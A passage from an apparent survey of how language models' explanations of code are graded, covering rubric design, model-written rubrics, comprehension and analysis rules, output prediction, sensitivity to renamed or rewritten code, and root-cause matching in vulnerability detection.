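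A criterion written for that question, such as "mentions that each integer appears on its own line", would have prevented the disagreement. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same choice. A general criterion might require a reply to include all relevant clinical facts, so the grader has to know what they are. If the criterion instead requires guidance on the dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg, the grader only has to check whether the reply includes it.

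The four-part rubric falls in between. Its rules differ from task to task but are the same for every piece of code within a task. For `last_index`, criteria of increasing specificity might look like this:

| Scope | Example criterion | What the grader must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Any explanation | It gives a clear and relevant reason | Whether the text makes sense |
| Any bug-detection case | It correctly describes the order in which loops and conditionals run | What order this code runs in |
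| `last_index` only | It states that the function returns at the first match | Whether the statement is there |

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) designed a rubric for explanations of any kind and tested it on tasks such as reading comprehension and essay scoring. A grader first checks which parts an explanation contains. The simplest type, a commentary, needs an action and a reason, while a justification also needs evidence. The grader then answers yes-or-no questions about qualities such as grammar, conciseness and coherence, and the answers lead to a verdict of good or bad. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately dropped qualities that applied only to particular tasks.

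A rubric like this can be reused almost anywhere, but it is a poor test of whether someone has understood code. Explanation A, which claims that the loop in `last_index` skips the last element, states a verdict and a reason in one short grammatical sentence, so it could well pass as a good commentary. The rubric's plausibility criterion applies only to explanations that offer evidence, and even then a false claim about a loop can be plausible.

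Pathak, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, had models grade students' programs with a general rubric and with a rubric written for each question, then compared the marks with those of human graders. On 150 submissions to algorithm problems, the specific rubrics raised the correlation with human marks from 0.562 to 0.825. On 80 submissions to an object-oriented programming exam, they made almost no difference (0.900 against 0.904).

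Pathak and colleagues suggest that the exam allowed little variety. Most students wrote something close to the model solution, and graders could see that solution under either rubric. The algorithm problems allowed several approaches, so a single model solution helped less. The rubric for checking whether two words are anagrams, for example, lists three routes to full marks: counting letters up for one word and down for the other, counting them separately and comparing the totals, or sorting both words. The grader identifies the student's route, then marks its steps.

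The size of the gain on the algorithm problems is somewhat suspect, because the human graders had used the same specific rubrics. A model that follows the same marking scheme as the humans should agree with them more, even if the scheme is no better. The result is useful because it shows that model graders can follow a detailed scheme, but it doesn't prove that specific rubrics measure understanding better.

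How the rubric was presented also affected the marks. When the model grader saw one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric, its marks on the exam fell below the human marks by an average of 11.5 out of 35. Judging criteria separately may limit the halo effect, but here it made the grader much too strict. A criterion such as "Open the specified file" is easier to apply fairly when the grader can see which other steps earn credit.

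The main drawback of specific rubrics is the work of writing them. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a separate rubric for each of 1,147 comparisons between two responses, about a quarter of them on coding. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria. Two annotators independently wrote a version of each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only the criteria the annotators agreed on. At four to six criteria per case, the 391 new cases in CodeRQ-Bench would need about 1,600 to 2,300 criteria, whereas Li and colleagues used 26 rules.

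The annotators for *RubricBench* also had to write their criteria from the instructions alone, without seeing the responses, so that no response could influence the criteria. Li and colleagues instead revised unclear rules during labelling. Seeing real chains helps annotators find gaps in a rule, but also makes it easier to adjust the rule to fit a verdict they have already reached. A sensible compromise would be to revise the rules on one set of chains and measure agreement on another.

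### Rubrics written by models

If specific rubrics are better but expensive, an obvious solution is to have a model write them. Sawada, Paleka and colleagues (2023) tried this early on in *ARB*, with advanced problems in mathematics and physics. They gave GPT-4 a few human-written rubrics and the reference solution to a new problem, and had it divide 10 points among the solution's steps. GPT-4 then used the rubric to grade its own attempts.

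The rubrics were fairly good. Human reviewers rated their coverage of the important steps at 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the type of problem. GPT-4's grading was less reliable. It gave undeserved credit in 18% to 40% of cases, and in 15% of symbolic mathematics cases it awarded points for a criterion that wasn't in the rubric. It never did the latter on the physics problems or the proofs. Its scores still correlated well with human scores, at 0.78 to 0.91.

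A rubric based on one reference solution can penalise a correct answer that uses a different method. Sawada and colleagues found this in at most 5% of correct solutions, but those came from GPT-4, which solved few of the problems. The figure is of little use for current models, which solve far more problems and so have more chances to use a method that the reference solution doesn't.

Models do much worse when they have to write criteria from the question alone. In *RubricBench*, a judge had to pick the better of two responses, which were chosen so that superficial qualities such as length often favoured the worse one. The best systems were right about 58% of the time with rubrics the models had written themselves, and about 85% of the time with the human rubrics. The judges could evidently apply good criteria but not come up with them. Zhang and colleagues also define a "hallucination rate",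 the share of a model's criteria that match nothing in the human rubric. The name is a little harsh, because a sensible criterion that the annotators overlooked would count as a hallucination.

Later work reports similar results. *GenRubric* (2026), which trains models to write rubrics, tested various systems on 700 questions for which experts had written rubrics. The rank correlation with the expert scores was only 0.29 for the large general model Qwen3.5-397B, and 0.22 for a smaller model specialised in writing rubrics. Giving models relevant domain knowledge seems to help. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models that could retrieve such knowledge wrote rubrics whose verdicts were closer to those from human rubrics.

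*CriticGen* (2026) instead lets the model see the answer before writing the rubric. It generates a new rubric for each pair of question and answer, aimed at the mistakes that answer might contain. One of its three groups of criteria covers whether the reasoning steps agree with each other and whether the conclusion follows from them, which is close to the consistency dimension for code. Seeing the answer first should make the criteria more relevant, but it removes the protection that the *RubricBench* annotators had, since a persuasive answer could influence the criteria used to judge it.

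A model-written rubric may be good enough for some uses and not others. Skalnes and colleagues took 105 health questions with expert-written rubrics and had three models write their own rubrics for the same questions. They then had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers to satisfy every criterion in a model's rubric, changing as little as possible, and measured what share of the expert criteria the answers had originally failed they now passed. If an answer had failed four expert criteria and the edit fixed one, the score would be 1/4.

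Editing answers to satisfy rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B did not improve them by the experts' criteria, and editing them to satisfy rubrics written by Opus 5 improved them only slightly. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited the answers to fail the models' criteria, they also did substantially worse on the experts' criteria. This suggests that a model-written rubric can be used to detect when answers have got worse, but that satisfying it is a poor way to improve them. The study covers medical answers from one model, so the result may not hold for code.

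Specific rubrics suit code with a known fault, because the root cause is already available as a reference and can serve as a criterion by itself. Lu and colleagues in effect graded their vulnerability reports this way. Correct code, which makes up half of DebugBench-RE, has no root cause to put in a rubric, so a grader has to rely on more general rules about reading the code and working out what it does.

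## Comprehension and analysis: whether the explanation describes the code correctly

Two of the rubric's four dimensions, comprehension and analysis, deal with the code itself. Comprehension means reading the code correctly, and analysis means working out correctly what it does. Li and colleagues wrote separate rules for summaries and for bug detection, and the boundary between comprehension and analysis differs between the two sets.

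### Rules for summaries

An explanation that leads to a summary passes on comprehension if it correctly identifies the code's inputs and return values, follows its loops and branches, and interprets its operations on data structures. It must also not describe functionality that the code lacks. To pass on analysis, it must correctly identify the roles of variables and function calls, describe the code at a suitable level of abstraction, and name the right algorithm or design pattern.

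The function `last_index` from the running example returns the first match when it should return the last. It can illustrate all seven rules, and each statement in the table breaks one of them.

| Dimension | What the explanation must get right | Statement that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Inputs and return values | "It returns True if the value is in the list." |
| Comprehension | Loops and branches | "It carries on after a match and returns the final one." |
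| Comprehension | Data structures | "It removes the value from the list." |
| Comprehension | No invented functionality | "It raises an error if the list is empty." |
| Analysis | Roles of variables and calls | "`i` holds an element of the list." |
| Analysis | Level of abstraction | "It sets `i` to 0, compares `xs[0]` with `value`, then sets `i` to 1." |
| Analysis | Algorithm or pattern | "It uses binary search." |

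Most of these statements are false. The one about the level of abstraction is true whenever the first element doesn't match, but it describes the steps without explaining what they achieve. "It processes a list" would be too vague. The rule includes no test for the right level, so two careful graders could disagree about an explanation that falls between the two.

"It returns the last position of the value" is a more tempting mistake than any in the table because the function's name suggests it. This breaks the rule about loops and branches, since the loop stops at the first match. Relying on the name will lead a model to make the mistake and a grader to miss it.

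### Rules for bug detection

The comprehension rules cover less in bug detection. The explanation must be right about parameters, return values and how the code reads, changes or steps through its data structures, but only where these are relevant to a bug. A model therefore does not have to describe a whole program to explain one faulty loop. However, half of the programs in the sample have no bug. If a model misreads a parameter in one of these programs and then reports that it has no bugs, it is unclear whether the model has broken any comprehension rule.

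Under the analysis rules, the explanation must acknowledge every bug that affects observable behaviour and describe the order in which conditionals, loops and function calls run. It must not describe conditionals that are unreachable or don't exist, or claim that the code does something like sorting or filtering when it doesn't.

The requirement to acknowledge every bug matters because some of the programs contain several. Suppose `last_index` also started its loop at position 1 instead of 0. An explanation that mentioned only the direction of the search would be correct but incomplete, and a developer who followed it would write a function that still missed a value at the front of the list. An explanation needn't mention an unused variable, because the variable doesn't change what the program does.

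Taken literally, the rule about unreachable conditionals is too broad, because the fact that a branch can never run may be the most useful thing to say about a program. The rule is presumably meant for explanations that treat such a branch as if it did run, which is how Hu and colleagues define the corresponding error in their work on vulnerabilities.

Applying these rules also takes detailed knowledge of the programming language. One of the correct chains that Li and colleagues print concerns a C++ program that finds the widest gap between neighbouring points along the x-axis. According to the chain, storing the x-coordinates in a `set` removes duplicates and leaves the rest sorted. This is true because a C++ `set` keeps its elements in order, though the same claim about a Python `set` would be false. A careless grader might conclude that the model had invented the sorting, because the program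 never calls a sorting function.

### Grading Explanations A and B

Explanation A claims that `last_index` is buggy because the loop skips the last element. The loop does not skip it, so the explanation fails on comprehension. The same error also makes it fail on analysis, because it never mentions the real bug, which is that the function returns at the first match.

Explanation B does much better on comprehension, because it describes the loop correctly and gives the right return value, 0, for the value 3 in [3, 5, 3]. On analysis, it gets the order of execution right and invents no conditionals. It still fails, because it doesn't mention the bug, which is that the code should have returned 2.

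This result is slightly odd because Explanation B describes the code accurately until its last sentence. The rule that an explanation must acknowledge every bug ties the analysis score to the answer. Any explanation that finds nothing wrong with a buggy program fails on analysis, however well it describes the code. The rule doesn't apply to a correct program, so a model can report a bug that isn't there without violating the rule. Someone who wants to measure understanding separately from the verdict would do better to record this rule on its own.

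### The boundary between the dimensions

Following the loops and branches counts as comprehension in a summary, but describing the order in which they run counts as analysis in bug detection. Invented code is classified the same way, so a model that describes a check for an empty list that `last_index` doesn't contain fails on comprehension in a summary and on analysis in bug detection.

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations for each task, and 20 of each 100 get the order of a loop wrong but are otherwise correct. Its pass rates would be as follows.

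| Task | Comprehension | Analysis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Bug detection | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The model makes the same mistake equally often in both tasks, so someone comparing the dimensions would be wrong to conclude that it reads code better but analyses it worse when looking for bugs.

The position of the boundary between dimensions doesn't affect the overall pass rate or the overall labels in CodeRQ-Bench. It matters to anyone who uses the dimensions to find a model's weaknesses or to choose what to train it on. The simplest remedy is to record the kind of error, such as a misread loop, and compare those records across tasks instead of the totals for each dimension.

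### Groundedness and validity

Lee and Hockenmaier's survey divides the criteria for reasoning differently, but two of its categories, groundedness and validity, look similar to comprehension and analysis. A step is grounded if it is true according to the query. A step is valid if it contains no errors of inference. Some researchers take this to mean that the step follows from the earlier steps, and others only that it doesn't contradict them. In mathematics, validity usually means that the calculation is correct.

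Their example is the false claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the query gives the year as 1955, the claim is ungrounded. If earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the claim is invalid, because those facts put his death in 1955.

When the question is about code, the code is part of the query, so a statement that misdescribes it is ungrounded. An example is "The loop in `last_index` starts at position 1." The statement "The loop runs forward and returns at the first match, so it gives 2 for the value 3 in [3, 5, 3]" has grounded premises, but the inference is invalid.

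Comprehension is broader than groundedness, though, because describing code correctly requires working out what its instructions do as well as reading them. A reader can see the line `return i`, but has to follow the loop to tell that the function returns 0 for [3, 5, 3]. When applied to a summary, comprehension therefore includes some of what Lee and Hockenmaier would call validity.

Groundedness and validity apply to individual steps, whereas the rules for code also cover what the explanation leaves out. A line-by-line narration of `last_index` could be grounded and valid at every step but too detailed for a summary. An explanation that correctly describes only one of two bugs could also pass at every step but would fail on analysis.

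A grader that is good at catching misread code may not be good at catching faulty inferences. Lee and Hockenmaier compared automatic graders on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, and found only a weak correlation between their results for groundedness and for validity. One grader, a small model trained to judge whether one passage supports another, did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 percentage points below general language models on validity. The questions were about everyday knowledge and the graders are now old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to code. The result is still a good reason to test a grader separately on misread code and on faulty inferences.

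### Predicting what a program returns

An easier way to test whether a model understands a program is to ask what the program will return. The best-known benchmark of this kind is CRUXEval, which *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes and extends to longer programs. CRUXEval contains 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model has to predict the output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. A script can mark the answers, so nobody has to read an explanation.

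But one correct prediction is weaker evidence than a correct description. A model that wrongly treats `last_index` as searching from the back will still correctly predict that the function returns 1 for the value 3 in [5, 3]. Its prediction will be wrong only when the value occurs more than once, as in [3, 5, 3].

Such a benchmark also tests something different when the model can use tools. *Codoku* (2026) reports that the model GLM 5.2, working as an agent, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks within five minutes each. An agent can simply run the function, so its success may show very little about whether it can explain the code.

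A wrong prediction shows that the model made a mistake but doesn't identify it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give an example in which the explanation does. A function starts with a set containing the number 1 and adds numbers while the set has fewer than *n* members. For *n* = 1, the set is already large enough, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder predicted 3, with an explanation that the loop would run once. When the researchers told it that the answer was wrong, it rechecked the loop condition and corrected both its reasoning and its answer.

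*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts mistakes like this into nine categories. Misjudging whether a loop should continue is a control flow error. Other categories include misreading the input, using the wrong position in a list, skipping statements and miscalculating. The comprehension and analysis rules cover most of these, but none is about arithmetic. If a model follows a program correctly but adds two numbers wrong and so predicts the wrong output, a grader would have to decide whether that shows a failure to understand the code.

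Skill at predicting outputs doesn't necessarily help with other work either. Researchers at Meta added records of running Python programs to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. But after further training, the versions with and without the records scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software projects (18.4% with the records and 18.6% without).

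### How much models rely on names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how much summaries of code depend on the names in it. They replaced the names of classes, functions and variables without changing the program's behaviour. Some of the new names were neutral placeholders such as `var1`, some came from unrelated fields such as medicine, and some were misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. GPT-4o then scored summaries of the original and renamed code out of 100.

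| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Contest programs, original | Contest programs, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The classes came from ClassEval, which uses long, descriptive names. One class implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game and described how a player wins when the code had its original names. After the names were replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Under the rubric, this is a failure of abstraction, which can occur even when each sentence about the grid is true.

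The contest programs came from LiveCodeBench. Their variable names are typically about two characters long, so renaming the variables removes little information, and the models could usually recognise the algorithm from its structure.

CodeRQ-Bench's summaries also describe ClassEval methods that keep their original names, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning chains. Some of the 81% that the annotators labelled correct may therefore rely more on well-chosen names than on a close reading of the code. The labels can't show how many, because an explanation guided by a good name is just as correct as one worked out from the code's logic.

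The purpose of a program may be clear only from the names in it, so a model shouldn't necessarily be expected to recognise Minesweeper without them. More surprisingly, Le and colleagues found that renaming also reduced accuracy at predicting outputs, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, even though what a program returns doesn't depend on its variable names. They think that models use familiar names to recall similar code from training instead of working through the program.

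### Twelve kinds of failure in vulnerability reports

The best evidence on which errors are common in practice comes from Lu and colleagues. The experts who checked 400 of their model grader's labels also sorted the faulty explanations into twelve types of failure in four groups. They developed these categories from the explanations rather than from a fixed list. They agreed on guidelines using 40 explanations, then coded the other 360 independently.

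| Group | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Wrong focus | Examines code that has nothing to do with the vulnerability |
| Code structure and meaning | Data flow | Loses track of where a value goes or how the code changes it |
| Code structure and meaning | Control flow | Misjudges which code can run or when a loop ends |
| Code structure and meaning | Within a function | Misunderstands a local calculation or operation |
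| Code structure and meaning | Across functions | Misunderstands a call, or an interaction with memory, files or threads |
| Logic | Incomplete evidence | Ignores code that counts against its claim |
| Logic | False cause | Blames a superficial feature of the code |
| Logic | False premise | Makes a wrong assumption, for example about a library function |
| Logic | Contradiction | Makes claims that conflict with each other |
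| Generation | Invention | Refers to variables or calls that don't exist |
| Generation | Over-inference | Builds an implausible attack from weak clues |
| Generation | Redundancy | Repeats itself or adds generic remarks |

GPT-5 then used these categories to sort all 2,846 explanations with a mismatched root cause. One explanation can have several failures, so Lu and colleagues measured GPT-5's agreement with the human readers partly by the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both assigned divided by the number at least one assigned. If the readers choose "control flow" and "false cause" and GPT-5 chooses only "control flow", the index is 1/2. The overall index was 0.73, and the average kappa was 0.72. This agreement is high enough to show which groups are common, but small differences between individual types could easily come from sorting mistakes.

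Errors of structure and logic were the most common kind for all ten models. Ignoring contrary evidence and misunderstanding code within a single function were consistently among the most frequent types. GPT-5 found 109 cases of ignored evidence in DeepSeek-V3's 456 outputs and 66 cases of misunderstood code in Claude Sonnet 4's. Inventing code was less common and tended to decrease in more advanced models, with 21 cases for Grok 4. These results suggest that checking only whether the named variables and calls exist would miss most of the faulty explanations.

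Under the four-part rubric, misreading data flow or control flow clearly breaks the comprehension or analysis rules, but ignoring evidence is harder to classify. Suppose a model reports that copying some text could overflow a buffer, but overlooks an earlier check that rejects text that is too long. Everything it says about the copying may be accurate. The comprehension and analysis rules for bug detection penalise an explanation for omitting a bug, but not explicitly for omitting a safeguard. A grader would probably have to rely on a consistency rule that forbids conclusions without enough support in the code.

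Failures also tend to occur together. Lu and colleagues describe how misreading a branch can lead to a false premise, and then to an unsupported claim about the cause. Counting every failure would make these errors look like separate weaknesses, when correcting the first might have prevented the rest.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Lu and colleagues also tested whether correct explanations stay correct after changes to the code that shouldn't matter. They used 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a set of small synthetic programs with known vulnerabilities, because rewriting real projects automatically could easily alter the vulnerability. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied 26 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming variables and adding dead code, which has no effect on the result. They did not change the lines containing the root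 cause. Each rewritten program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its meaning was unchanged.

The reasoning score combines two quantities. Recall, *R*, is the share of vulnerable programs for which the model gives both the right verdict and the right root cause. Precision, *P*, falls when the model wrongly reports vulnerabilities in safe code. The score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

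DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a precision of 78.3% and a recall of 72.0% before the rewriting, for a score of 75.0. Afterward, its precision was almost the same at 77.4%, but its recall fell to 46.2% and its score to 57.8. It found far fewer real vulnerabilities but raised no more false alarms.

Lu and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 26.7% when the model received only the code and its context, and by 14.5% when the prompt also named the type of vulnerability. Averaging the ten models' scores shows that these figures are percentage points, so the relative falls are considerably larger.

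| Prompt | Original code | Rewritten code | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and context only | 53.5 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 50% |
| Type of vulnerability named | 62.0 | 47.5 | 14.5 | 23% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.1 to 22.9, while QwQ-32B fell only from 89.1 to 72.1. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 51.5 to 57.8 when the prompt named the type of vulnerability, and Lu and colleagues found that the model had explicitly recognised the rewriting.

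These results show that many correct explanations depended on features of the code unrelated to the vulnerability, but not that the models understood nothing. Renaming variables removes information that programmers also rely on, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite research in which it made code harder for people to understand. Lu and colleagues give no scores for human experts on the rewritten programs, so it is unclear how much of the fall is specific to language models.

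The effect of naming the vulnerability type also suggests that part of the difficulty was knowing where to look. Dead code gives a model more places to search, and a hint about what to search for would help even if the model read each line no better. Because the score requires both a correct verdict and a correct cause, a model that missed the vulnerability would score the same as one that found it but explained it wrongly.

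The comparison has some problems. The paper leaves open whether the models saw the original programs with the revealing comments and names still in place. If they did, some of the fall came from losing those hints. The published recall figures also imply that the original set had 50 vulnerable programs and the rewritten set had 52, although a difference of two programs can't explain a fall this large. The programs are also synthetic and self-contained, so the result may not hold for large projects, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

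Later studies of coding agents on real projects support the same conclusion, although they measure results instead of explanations. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) found that agents repairing software were sensitive to rewritten code, but that one of the most robust models with one set of tools was the most fragile with another. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to produce inputs that triggered vulnerabilities. Its success rate fell from 63.3% to 23.3% after renaming, but only to 53.3% after dead code was added.

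Zhu and colleagues also let the agent rewrite the code before analysing it. When they told it which standard change they had made, such as renaming, it recovered an average of 25.9 percentage points, evidently repairing much of the damage. It recovered only 3.5 points when the changes were ones programmers ordinarily make, such as moving repeated code into a separate function. Those changes leave most names alone, so losing helpful names can't be the only reason that altered code is harder for models to analyse.

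## Conclusion: whether the verdict names the right cause

The rubric's third dimension, conclusion, concerns where the reasoning ends up. The conclusion can differ from the model's final answer, and the root cause the model names can be wrong even when the conclusion and the final answer are both right.

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, quote a reply whose final answer contradicts its conclusion. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 whether a program was open to command injection, in which an attacker slips extra commands into text that the program passes to the operating system. The program checked for semicolons but not for other special characters such as `$`. The model's reply identified this gap and concluded that command injection was possible, but then gave "safe" as its final answer.

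The table compares this reply with the two explanations of `last_index`, which returns the first match in a list when it should return the last.

| Reply | Final answer | Conclusion of the reasoning | Root cause named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | Buggy (right) | Buggy | The loop skips the last element (wrong) |
| Explanation B | Not buggy (wrong) | Not buggy | None |
| PaLM 2 | Safe (wrong) | Command injection is possible | The program lets special characters through (right) |

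### Rules for conclusions

Li and colleagues require the reasoning behind a summary to address the code's main function and to cover every significant branch and edge case that affects the summary. It must also leave out analysis that doesn't help explain the code's purpose. For `last_index`, the reasoning has to establish that the function searches a list for a value and returns the position of the first match. It also has to mention the −1 for an absent value, because callers must handle that result. The rule doesn't define "significant", so graders may disagree about minor branches in longer functions, such as one that only logs a message.

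In bug detection, the reasoning must give one unambiguous verdict and tie it to the defect analysed. "There may be a problem with repeated values, but this could be intended" would fail. The reasoning must also not rely on unstated assumptions about the specification, libraries or inputs. For example, calling `last_index` correct because it "returns the position of the value" assumes, without saying so, that each value occurs only once.

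Ullah and colleagues give a real example of a mistaken assumption about a library. GPT-4 flagged a login function as vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text from an attacker becomes part of a database command. But the function passed the command and the user's text to the library separately, and the library made the text harmless.

Explanation A does surprisingly well under these rules. It gives one verdict and ties it to a specific place, the end of the loop, and neither rule explicitly requires the defect to be real. A grader could perhaps fail it for assuming that `range` stops one position early. Explanation B also gives one clear verdict, but it reports no defect to tie the verdict to, and the rules don't say what should support a verdict of "not buggy".

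A stricter grader could require the code to support the conclusion, and then both explanations would fail. Read literally, the two conclusion rules mostly check that the model has committed to an answer. Neither directly checks whether the model has named the right cause, so other parts of the rubric have to catch the errors.

### Comparing the cause with a reference

Vulnerability researchers usually use root-cause matching to check whether a model has named the right cause. They start with a flaw from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and find the code change that fixed it. They infer what was wrong from the catalogue's description, the developer's note on the change and the changed lines. A grader then decides whether the model's explanation gives the same cause.

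An early system of this kind was SecLLMHolmes, which Ullah and colleagues built to test models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on 228 pieces of code. Three security experts wrote reference explanations of about 100 words for 48 of them and discussed these until they agreed. One of the three then wrote the other 180 alone. GPT-4 reduced each model's reply to a verdict and a 100-word summary of its reasons, which the system compared with the reference in three ways:

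- ROUGE, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, had to exceed 0.34.
- The similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning, had to exceed 0.84.
- GPT-4 had to answer "yes" when asked whether the two explanations agreed.

The reasoning counted as correct if it passed at least two of the three measures. GPT-4 classified 48 of 50 sample pairs correctly by itself, so it is odd that the two cruder measures could override it. Later studies, including the one by Lu and colleagues, generally rely on a model grader alone.

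One test program shows what a grader has to catch. It copies a user's text into a buffer and replaces each ampersand with a five-character code. The program accepts up to 31 characters and its buffer holds 129, or about four characters of output per character of input. An input of 26 ampersands overflows the buffer because it needs 130 characters plus one to mark the end of the string.

A version of PaLM 2 correctly classified this program as vulnerable. Its explanation identified the right type of vulnerability and the right buffer, but wrongly gave the cause as a missing check for input longer than the buffer. The program already rejects any input of 32 characters or more, so a developer who added that check would change nothing.

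### Lucky hits

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) call a report a lucky hit if it correctly identifies a vulnerability but its reasoning is faulty. Their system, also called DREA, uses one model to plan an investigation and another to search the project's files for evidence. They tested it on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions, and compared it with the same planning models given only the function.

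The grader, GPT-4.1, receives the CVE description, the fix, the vulnerability type and the model's final analysis. It checks four things, illustrated here with one of the paper's examples. A web application lets users publish drafts. The publishing function looks safe because it calls `require_permission` first, but that call checks only whether the user may publish in general, not whether they may publish this particular draft.

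| Criterion | What a correct explanation would say here |
|---|---|
| Type of vulnerability | Faulty authorisation |
| Code elements | The call to `require_permission` |
| Root cause | The call doesn't specify which draft to check |
| Exploitation mechanism | An attacker supplies the identifier of someone else's draft |

An explanation that cited poor validation of the identifier would point to nearly the same place but get the root cause wrong. Sun and Meng found that faulty explanations often cited "insufficient input validation" whatever the vulnerability was.

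The grader returns one overall judgment, accurate or inaccurate. If *TP* is the number of vulnerable functions that the model correctly reports as vulnerable, then

lucky hit rate = (number of those reports with inaccurate reasoning) / *TP*.

| Planning model | Method | Vulnerable functions reported (of 100) | With accurate reasoning | Lucky hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function alone | 39 | 23 | 41% |
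| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function alone | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function alone | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% |

With DREA, every model produced more accurate explanations, although the lucky hit rate rose for two of the three. The rate can be misleading by itself, because a model that reports very little can have a low rate. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of correct reports rose by 41, but the number with accurate reasoning rose by only 13.

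Sun and Meng attribute the higher rates to the extra vulnerabilities being harder to explain. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 45% of the patched functions as vulnerable with DREA, up from 32%, so some of the new hits may come from flagging more functions in general.

The problem is smaller but still present in newer models. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 pairs of C and C++ functions. A model got a pair right if it flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the patched one. To be right for the right reason, it also had to identify a line that an attacker could exploit and give an explanation that a model grader accepted.

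| Model | Pairs right | Right for the right reason | Share with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 84 | 73 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59 | 42 | 29% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 52 | 44 | 15% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 47 | 35 | 26% |

These shares aren't directly comparable with the lucky hit rates, because a pair counts only if the model also clears the patched function. But they show that checking the reason can change a ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was seven pairs ahead of Sonnet 5.5 on verdicts alone, and two behind when the reason also had to be right.

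### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026), in *QuiLL*, score the reasoning by its similarity to the reference, without asking a grader whether the two agree. They convert both texts into embeddings *u* and *v* and calculate the cosine similarity,

*cs* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which approaches 1 as the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then combine it with the verdict, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

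score = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × *cs*.

Safdar and colleagues gave the verdict more weight because they consider finding the vulnerability the main objective. A correct verdict would score 0.6 even with completely unrelated reasoning (*cs* = 0), and a wrong verdict would score at most 0.4.

A flaw in the multimedia software GPAC illustrates the score. GPAC used numbers from a video file as array indexes without checking that they were in range.

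| Model | Verdict | Explanation | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safe | The code validates its input sufficiently | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Vulnerable | Generic buffer overflows and unrelated code | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Vulnerable | Unchecked input leads to out-of-range array positions | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Vulnerable | The unchecked numbers, identified by name | 0.73 | 0.89 |

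Llama's answer named the wrong cause but still had a similarity score of 0.74, only 0.09 lower than that of Qwen's answer, which named the right one. GPT-4's reasoning contradicts the reference, yet its score is slightly higher than Llama's. Embeddings are good at detecting that two texts share a topic, but identifying the root cause here depends on distinguishing "the code checks the array position" from "the code does not check the array position", which have the same topic and almost the same words.

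Similarity has some value, since it ranked the two correct explanations above the two wrong ones. Safdar and colleagues also cite the clear separation between good and bad scores as evidence that their measure works. They report that correct verdicts with a similarity of at least 0.55 score between 0.82 and 0.95. But 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.82, so the formula guarantees the lower limit whether or not those explanations name the right cause.

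Matching the location has a similar weakness. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism.

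One of these changes, to the file-transfer tool curl, left a pointer to memory that the program would release too early. Four models instead reported a memory leak, meaning that the program never releases the memory. They identified the right file and kind of operation, but a developer who followed their reports would look for a missing release when the problem was the existing one.

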